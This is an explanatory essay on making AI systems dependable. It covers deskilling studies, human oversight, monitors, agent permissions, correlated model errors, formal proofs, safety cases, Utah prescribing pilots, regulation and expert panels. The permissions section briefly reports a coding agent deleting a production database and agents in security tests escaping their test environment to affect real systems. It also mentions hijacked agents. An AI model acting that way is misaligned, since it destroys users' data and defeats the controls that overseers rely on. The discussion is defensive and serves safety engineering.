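The best-known evidence that people lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

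If the doctors had come to rely on the software's markings, they would also be worse at noticing what it missed. But the study's design can't show that the software caused the fall. The patients before and after were different people, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long they spent inspecting the bowel. With the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before the software was introduced. That difference could be chance, or a sign that something besides the software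 had changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the software period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so a loss of skill might be real but temporary. A temporary loss would still matter for a reviewer, who works with the system every day.

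In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. The evidence for a loss of skill is weak, but both precautions seem worthwhile because the records would show whether a hospital's doctors are losing skill.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

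Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches are flawed because most of the evidence suggests people can't do the job these policies give them. An agency can satisfy the first kind of policy by having a clerk approve everything. The other two depend on officials knowing when to overrule an algorithm, and research suggests they usually choose badly.

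Green's second objection is that such policies make faulty systems easier to adopt. When critics point to a high error rate, defenders reply that a person makes the final decision, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

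Courts have also treated human judgment as a safeguard. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it must then be accurate enough to justify those changes.

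Green would require an agency to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that experiments support the proposed form of oversight. The public would then have to review and approve the algorithm before the agency could use it. This is the strongest part of Green's argument. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping, since the lung pathologists mostly did, and child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. But these exceptions support Green's demand for evidence, because whether a check works seems to depend on the people, the task and the tool. A human decision-maker can also listen to someone's circumstances and answer for the outcome, which matters even if accuracy doesn't improve.

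### Checks that help

One promising design has reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the system's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this and similar ways of making people think first reduced overreliance on wrong advice, compared with just showing the advice and an explanation, although participants disliked the designs that helped most. Reviewers can still make mistakes this way, as the pathologists who overturned 38 correct judgements had also made their own estimates first. Judging first also isn't always necessary. In a 2026 trial summarised in *AI Consilium* that year, doctors did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone.

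An independent first reading by a person also helps locate the system's errors, because many of them appear as disagreements. Suppose the system errs on 100 of 100,000 cases and the person errs on 5%. If their errors are unrelated, the person is right on 95 of the system's 100 errors. Those 95 cases appear as disagreements, along with about 5,000 in which only the person is wrong. A second expert who settles the disagreements then meets a system error about once in 54 cases instead of once in 1,000. However, a person must still read every case in full, and the benefit shrinks if the same cases are hard for both the person and the system.

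*Selective referral* saves that labour by sending people only the cases where they are likely to help. In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues trained a program to decide, for each mammogram, whether to rely on an AI system or a radiologist. In British screening, it reduced false alarms by 25% compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and cut the radiologists' work by 66%. These figures were calculated from old records, but the Swedish mammography trial, which also used AI to decide how many radiologists read each image, had results in the same direction. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update also found better results where people and AI divided the work, though the studies differed in other ways that could explain this. Selective referral can't catch errors that the system makes confidently, so it depends on the quality of the ranking used to draw the risk-coverage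 curve.

Showing reviewers how uncertain a system is can help them decide which outputs to check closely. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

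That is a useful gain, but the test may overstate it, because the researchers inserted the errors and the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a model makes a mistake of its own, similar models may make it too and show a green light. This may be one reason the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit, on average, from displaying an AI system's confidence.

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in their work, as airports do by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If a reviewer catches 50 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is roughly 40% to 60%. If the system makes one error per 1,000 outputs, collecting the same evidence from real errors would take about 100,000 reviews, and someone would have to find the errors the reviewer missed. Planting errors also keeps reviewers from seeing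 only correct outputs. The planted errors need to be as hard to spot as real ones, and someone has to remove them before they take effect.

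## Building a dependable system around a fallible model

A twin-engine airliner can lose an engine and still land safely, so the aircraft is more dependable than either of its engines. Safety engineers hope to make machine-learning systems more dependable than the models inside them by adding safeguards that detect failures or limit the damage. Human review is one, but people miss many errors, so engineers also use safeguards that don't depend on anyone's attention.

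### Limits on where a system works and what it can do

The simplest safeguard is a *restricted operational domain*. A robotaxi company can keep its cars on streets it has mapped, and a hospital can limit a model to adult chest X-rays from scanners it has tested. This prevents failures that engineers can link to a known condition, such as location, speed or the patient's age. The restriction fails when the system can't tell that it has left its domain. Software can easily check a car's position on a map, but it has to perceive ice on the road, and its perception may be what is failing. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 deals with cars that work as designed but meet a situation beyond their abilities.

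A *runtime monitor* checks a system while it works and switches to a simpler controller before the system leaves safe limits. In the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller does the normal work and a simple one, which engineers can verify thoroughly, stands by. For a car, the monitor might compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance the car needs to stop:

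d = v × t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. At 50 kilometres an hour, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, d is about 21 metres. If an obstacle comes closer than that, the monitor brakes. This rule doesn't depend on why the main software hasn't braked, so the monitor can catch planning errors that no engineer foresaw.

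The monitor can't react to an obstacle it doesn't detect. If it uses the same camera and vision software as the main controller, it will miss any cyclist the controller misses. The fallback also needs a safe action to take. Stopping is usually safe for a car, but not on a railway crossing, and Waymo's stopped cars blocked emergency vehicles during the San Francisco power cut. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback controller has to be able to fly the plane.

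For AI agents, the equivalent safeguard is *limited permissions*. Pan and colleagues advise organisations to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but to give it no more authority than untrusted software. A separate gate, which the agent can't switch off, should check every action that has an outside effect. Replit's coding agent could not have deleted the production database if it had lacked permission to delete anything there, however badly it misread its instructions. The same limits apply to an agent that an attacker has hijacked.

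Permissions fail when they are too broad, or when several permitted actions do harm together. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and send email can leak the records. The mechanism that enforces permissions can also have flaws. Pan and colleagues cite security tests in which agents found a network route out of the test environment and affected real systems. When one agent delegates to another, Pan and colleagues recommend checking each consequential action against the user's original authorisation, because a summary passed between agents may omit a restriction.

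Making actions reversible limits the damage from errors that get past the other safeguards. A company can keep deleted files for 30 days or hold large payments overnight. This helps only if somebody notices the error in time and the agent can't delete the backup as well. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending a confidential email or giving a patient a drug.

### Redundancy and common causes

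Redundancy means having two or more channels do the same job, so that the system fails only if all of them fail. If each of two channels fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses (0.001 × 0.001).

But channels often fail for a shared reason, such as a power cut or the same programming mistake. Let p be the failure probability of each channel and β the fraction of its failures that have a common cause. Engineers call this the beta-factor model:

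P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 10%, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 uses, 100 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 uses |
| 1% | 91,000 uses |
| 10% | 9,900 uses |
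| 50% | 2,000 uses |
| 100% | 1,000 uses |

Adding a third channel with the same weakness hardly helps, because the common cause disables all three. Designers gain more by making the channels different. The National Academies suggest supplementing a car's cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A camera can fail in the dark, but lidar still works because it supplies its own light. The sensors can still share a power supply, and some component has to combine their readings.

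That combining component can itself fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include it in their formula for three language models that vote:

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two models fail)

Here v is the probability that the voting software fails, and the system fails at least that often however many models vote. The team tested the arrangement by having it read chemicals' official hazard codes from web pages. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 87, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 90. The majority vote was wrong once in 90 runs, so it did better than the two weaker models but didn't beat the best one. The test covered only nine chemicals, too few to rank the vote against GPT-5-mini with any confidence.

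### Different language models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can make the same errors, so buying from several companies does not guarantee independent channels. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve and make fewer errors, a larger share of the remaining errors may therefore be common to all of them.

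A panel of models is therefore worth much less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and estimated the number of independent votes with a standard statistical formula:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the result is 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong about 9% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. That can't fully explain the result, because Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different kind of task.

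Choosing a checker from another developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. In one set of tests, where each model's verdict was read from its internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. At those correlations, the two checkers would both accept 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims, respectively. In the tests themselves, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and the share rose slightly when the verdicts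 were read a second way. A more accurate checker would usually help more than one from a different company.

Shared errors also limit what any voting scheme can achieve. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave the same problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems and 7.9% of the coding tasks, so no method of choosing among their answers could have been right on more than 94.8% of the mathematics problems or 92.1% of the coding tasks. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions and the best single model was right on 90.5%, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%.

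The most favourable evidence for redundancy comes from software. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a missile-defence program from the same specification, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had to read.

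Voting still made the software about three times as reliable. A single program failed 387 times in a million tests on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed less than once. Redundancy is therefore worth having when an extra program costs little, but a safety calculation that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 100.

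### When a machine can check the answer

A model's error rate matters much less if a dependable checker exists for its output. Suppose a model writes a valid proof in one attempt out of 50, and a reviewer accepts every valid proof but also 1% of the invalid ones. For every two valid proofs, the reviewer will accept about one invalid proof (98 × 1%), so about a third of the accepted proofs are wrong. If a checker accepts no invalid proofs, the model's failures only waste computing time.

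Proof checkers come very close to making a system dependable even when its model is fallible. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that hallucination does no harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is also small enough for experts to verify, unlike the model.

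In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had written in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People can trust the result without reading all of it, but they have to confirm that the formal statement at the top, with its definitions, expresses Fermat's theorem.

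The same method works on software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reported that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

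EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that these proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library. The proofs guarantee that, for inputs under 64 megabytes, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't cover other ways of calling the libraries, and they assume that a real machine behaves like the mathematical model of its processor and operating system. They also don't show that a library does its job correctly, so an image library could satisfy its proof and still return the wrong picture.

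A formal proof needs a precise definition of correct behaviour, and most learned components don't have one. Engineers can specify exactly when a runtime monitor must trigger braking or which actions a permission gate must block, so formal proof suits the safeguards around a model better than the model's own judgements.

Diagnosis has no comparable checker. A biopsy may settle whether a lump is cancer, but it is slow and invasive, and many conditions have no decisive test. Sentencing is even harder to check. A perfect forecast of reoffending wouldn't establish what punishment someone deserves, so a checker would have nothing to compare the sentence with. Software can check parts of such decisions, such as whether a dose is within the permitted range or a cited case exists, but a model that passes these checks can still prescribe the wrong drug.

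### Safety cases

When engineers can't prove that a system is safe, they have to use several kinds of weaker evidence to argue that it is safe enough. A safety case sets out that argument. It starts with a claim about a particular use, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Readers can then see which claim depends on which test, and what would follow if the test were misleading. Developers have to update the argument whenever the system changes.

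A safety case needs a critic who is free to reject it, because it can become a way to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and broke up, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe.

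General-purpose AI adds a difficulty because its uses are too varied to list. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. They concluded that using such systems in critical infrastructure is likely to create risks that current assurance methods cannot handle. Restricting a general-purpose model to one task makes the safety argument more manageable.

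### Staged release in Utah

A pilot in Utah combines a narrow task with gradual release. Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to choose from preapproved treatments. It can't prescribe oral drugs, and it doesn't treat severe acne. These restrictions probably protect patients more than the model's accuracy does, since most mistakes with a skin cream are mild and the patient can stop using it.

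For the first 100 patients in the pilot, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The pilot ends in October 2027.

If the reviewers find no serious errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate, by the rule of three, is 3/100, or 3%, after 100 patients and 3/500, or 0.6%, after 500. A rate of 0.6% would still mean 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the reviewers would have a 61% chance of seeing no serious errors in 500 patients. The first two stages can therefore reveal a badly faulty system, but rare harms will mostly appear later, when physicians check only a sample.

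The calculation also assumes that the reviewers would recognise every serious error, but they may depend on the same photographs and answers as the AI. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, both the AI and the physician could approve a retinoid cream, which doctors advise against in pregnancy. More reviewers wouldn't prevent this kind of error, called a common-cause failure. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That is useful evidence, but it can't reveal mistakes that the clinician and the system both made, and the disagreements may include harmless differences of opinion.

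An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore. If the first 250 contain no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If one renewal in 1,000 contained an error, the later sample would include one such error in every 10,000 renewals on average, and about ten patients would have been affected by then.

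In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The department also stresses that agreeing to relax rules for a pilot is not an endorsement of the technology. Discussing the acne pilot, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the system is a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

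### What current rules require

Aviation regulators are extending their existing methods cautiously. In 2024 EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, issued guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them, leaving more autonomous ones for later. The guidance adds "learning assurance", in which developers have to show that the training and test data cover the operational domain. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, and favours starting with applications where a failure would do less harm.

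For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts existing safety standards to components that use AI. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products written mainly by Phil Koopman, requires a safety case and lists the topics it must cover. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular road test, so the assessment depends heavily on how critically the assessor reads the safety case.

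The EU's AI Act applies to high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and to AI in products such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own laws. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names backup systems as one way to achieve robustness. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, avoid over-relying on their output, and override or stop them. Neither article sets a numerical limit on the failure rate. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

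## What expert bodies have concluded, and how they reached it

Health ministers and airline boards can't read every study of machine learning, so they rely on expert groups to judge the evidence. Five such groups published conclusions about reliability between March 2025 and November 2026. All five found shortcomings in current systems, but they asked different questions, and some of their conclusions are based on much better evidence than others.

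### What the groups concluded

The National Academies committee took up the narrowest question, machine learning in physical systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and described what engineers knew at the end of 2024. It left out purely digital systems such as chatbots, though it acknowledged that their failures can also cause harm. The committee found that machine learning now matches or exceeds human performance in many tasks, and that using it in physical systems brings both opportunities and risks (finding S-2). It also found that current machine-learning components "fall short of safety-critical standards" (finding S-3). They rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and they can't guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

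S-2 and S-3 can both be true, because a component can beat people on average and still fail badly in heavy rain. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich, who explained that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

S-3 is a finding about components, so it doesn't follow that every system containing them is unsafe. Waymo's cars depend on learned perception and still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The committee wants developers to put safeguards around the components and also to redesign the components so that their accuracy holds, and can be verified, throughout the operational domain.

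The committee's research agenda suggests that this is a long way off. Researchers still need tools for specifying what training data must cover and methods for proving properties of large neural networks. They also lack a general method for expressing and calibrating uncertainty about complex predictions. A classifier can assign a probability of 80% to a single label, but a self-driving car has to predict the paths of several pedestrians, which may depend on one another.

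The National Academies want manufacturers to demonstrate that a machine-learning system is safe enough before it is broadly used, with advance review similar to that of the boards that approve experiments on people. This is stricter than common medical practice, in which software that reads scans advises a doctor who remains responsible for the patient. Their committee considers that arrangement generally inconsistent with safety-critical engineering, where a system should meet its requirements without relying on a person to step in.

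The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers general-purpose AI, such as language models and the agents built on them. It is part of a series that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The report concluded that systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025, and that hallucinations and many other failures had become less likely, but that "no combination of methods ensures the high reliability required in critical domains". Methods such as training on deliberately difficult inputs, retrieving facts from a database, and trial runs in restricted environments make failures less common but usually don't eliminate them.

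A large improvement can still leave a system far from what a critical use requires. If a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, it makes a tenth as many errors, but a use that tolerates only one error in 100,000 needs the rate to fall by another factor of 1,000. Bengio and colleagues don't give a failure rate for critical domains, so readers can't tell from their conclusion whether a particular product is good enough. "Ensures" is also a strict standard, since a hospital may not need a guarantee if someone has measured the error rate there and found it low enough.

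The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July 2026 on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military. Its most direct statement about high-stakes use ends a passage on languages that AI handles poorly. The panel writes that AI systems are "not ready for use in high-stakes settings unless" people have properly adapted, constrained and tested them for the relevant languages and cultures. In Tigrinya, for example, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

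That sentence sets a condition, but it reads as a ban if it is quoted only as far as "unless". The panel also describes high-stakes uses that have worked. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and an existing care network made sure that patients got follow-up treatment. The panel recommends testing the whole system as people use it, including its tools, surroundings and users. It points out that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, which get nothing like the independent assessment that drugs and aircraft go through.

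The newest of the five conclusions, from November 2026, is that "stability and reliability remain insufficient in complex real-world tasks". It comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report makes the point in one sentence without citing a study for it, and is mostly about other risks and how well 24 countries are prepared for them. It shows that this view was still current among experts in late 2026, but adds little evidence.

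### Who writes the text and who can object

In a consensus committee, members from different fields read the evidence and revise a text until they can all accept it. This method suits a question like the one behind S-3, which neither machine-learning researchers nor safety engineers could answer well alone. But the process is slow. When committee members explained their findings in October 2025, their evidence was about ten months old. Consensus can also hide disagreement, because members who disagree may settle on wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

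A committee's conclusions also depend on who its members are. Members who start from aviation's failure rates will almost inevitably find that machine learning falls far short, while radiologists comparing software with their colleagues might reasonably accept much lower reliability.

The report by Bengio and colleagues is a reviewed synthesis of published research. A team of more than 30 people drafted it, and outside specialists commented on early versions. Senior researchers, representatives of companies and civil society, and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed the combined draft. The writers decided which comments to accept. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, so the presence of nominees from China and France doesn't mean that either government agrees with the report. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, is ultimately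 responsible for the report, but according to its disclaimer, it may not represent even his views.

This much review should catch many factual mistakes and one-sided summaries, but it can't make up for missing research. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that systematic tests of AI agents' reliability are scarce and not standardised. Their overview of agents in use relies on a December 2024 survey of 67 agents. The reviewers also included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies know their own systems best, but they have an interest in how the writers describe those systems' failures.

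The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describe their report as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full, so the report doesn't show whether all 40 accept the sentence about high-stakes settings. The panel worked quickly, first meeting on 3 March 2026 and releasing the report on 1 July. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a tension such a panel has to manage, in which governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Drawing members from every region also has a scientific benefit, and probably helps explain the report's attention to languages such as Tigrinya.

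The panel's independence is in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties wouldn't show that any particular conclusion is wrong, and it isn't obvious how they would bias the panel. An investor might want it to play down failures or to exaggerate the technology's power. The mistranslations come from a published study that anyone can check, but a general judgement about readiness is harder to check, so it depends more on trust in the people who made it.

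### What "around 60%" means

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, combined a panel with an opinion survey. Its president, Francesca Rossi, chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked on 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The survey drew 475 respondents from the society's wider community. Most of them, "around 60%", disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved (AAAI, 2025). Factuality here means not producing false statements. Trustworthiness also covers robustness, respect for human values, and whether people can understand the system.

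It would be a mistake to read this as 60% of 475 people. AAAI doesn't state how many answered the question, and just over 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on another topic, reasoning. If the share was similar for factuality, about 260 people answered and about 156 of them disagreed. For a random sample of that size, the usual margin of error would be about six percentage points either way:

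1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 260) ≈ 0.06

But this wasn't a random sample, because people decided for themselves whether to take part. Suppose that the whole community was evenly split, and that pessimists were one and a half times as likely to respond as optimists. The share of pessimists among the respondents would then be

(0.5 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.60

If pessimists were keener to respond, the survey could show a clear majority where none existed, and a larger survey with the same bias would too. Optimists may equally have been keener to respond, in which case 60% is too low. Most respondents were academics (67%), and just over half were in North America.

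The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its sample. "Soon" could mean one year or ten, and "solved" could mean no errors or few enough for ordinary use. Someone who expected hallucinations to fall by 90% within two years could still have disagreed that the problem would soon be solved. In the same survey, 59% agreed that trustworthiness as currently formulated is ill-defined, so many respondents were predicting progress on something they considered poorly defined. The result can't show whether respondents considered any system reliable enough for a particular job. Some objected to the framing and suggested that researchers should focus on risk and mitigation instead of "solving" the problem.

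AAAI's summary describes "most scientists" as pessimistic about a solution in the near future, but a survey of volunteers from one society can't establish that. The chapter on evaluation also reads too much into the survey when it suggests that the answers reveal a concern that companies are rushing AI into use. Of the respondents, 75% agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research, and 58% agreed that organisations would be reluctant to deploy AI without more compelling evaluation methods, but neither statement mentions companies rushing.

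A survey like this is more useful when it asks researchers about their own work, which they know directly. Ninety per cent of respondents spent more than a tenth of their time on evaluation, and 40% named the lack of suitable methods as the biggest obstacle to it.

### Asking experts for numbers

A forecasting panel asks for the probability of a specific event by a specific date, which avoids vague words such as "soon". For reliability, the question might be how likely it is that some model will answer at least 99% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly by the end of 2027. When the date arrives, the organisers can grade everyone's answers with the Brier score. Bengio and colleagues drew on work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, to make their scenarios for AI's future more specific. Because such forecasts concern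 what AI will be able to do, they don't show whether a hospital should rely on the system it has now.

Forecasters can also all be wrong in the same direction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and forecasters with a strong record put it at 2.3%. Several AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The same groups also underestimated progress on other benchmarks, which is stronger evidence of bad forecasting than one surprise, since events with an 8.6% chance do sometimes happen.

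Asking for exact dates doesn't remove the effect of wording either. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The answers differ by 69 years, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

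*Structured elicitation* is a way of testing experts before relying on their judgement. In a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis, experts first estimate quantities that the organisers already know, giving for each a range that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. An expert whose ranges contain it in only four cases out of ten is overconfident and gets little weight on the real questions. Organisers could apply this to machine learning by asking experts to predict a sepsis model's error rate at several hospitals that have already measured it, and then at one that hasn't. Experts who did well on the known hospitals might still be wrong about an unusual one, but someone could later check their estimate. None of the five groups gave a failure rate or probability of that kind in its conclusions.

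### Shared members and shared sources

The agreement among the five groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share contributors. Dietterich served on the National Academies' committee and the AAAI panel, and was a senior adviser on the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio chairs that report, co-chairs the UN panel and contributed to a chapter of AAAI's report. Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, advised Bengio's team on the safety report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the World Internet Conference report, informally reviewed the safety report.

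They share sources too. Both the UN panel and Qiao and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report*, so a mistake in it could reappear in their work and look like independent confirmation. The formula for the number of effective votes on a panel of language models applies equally to people. If the average correlation between the five groups' errors were 0.5, they would count as

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7

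independent votes. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a field where few people know both machine learning and safety engineering. A minister who wants more certainty would learn more from a new measurement than from a sixth panel with many of the same members.

### What later evidence has changed

Some of these conclusions were soon out of date. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explained why they had started to publish updates between editions. Their 2026 edition, published in February, has also dated. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, could complete tasks that take a person about three hours, at an 80% success rate. The shortage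 of systematic tests of agents has also eased, because the Princeton team published the first version of its reliability measurements in the same month as the report.

Later evidence supports the finding that systems are becoming more reliable. Newer models resist hidden instructions better, and the most accurate agents in the Princeton tests rarely broke a rule. The statement that no combination of methods ensures high reliability still holds for diagnosis and sentencing, but it now needs an exception for tasks where a proof checker can verify the model's output, which include much of mathematics and some properties of software.

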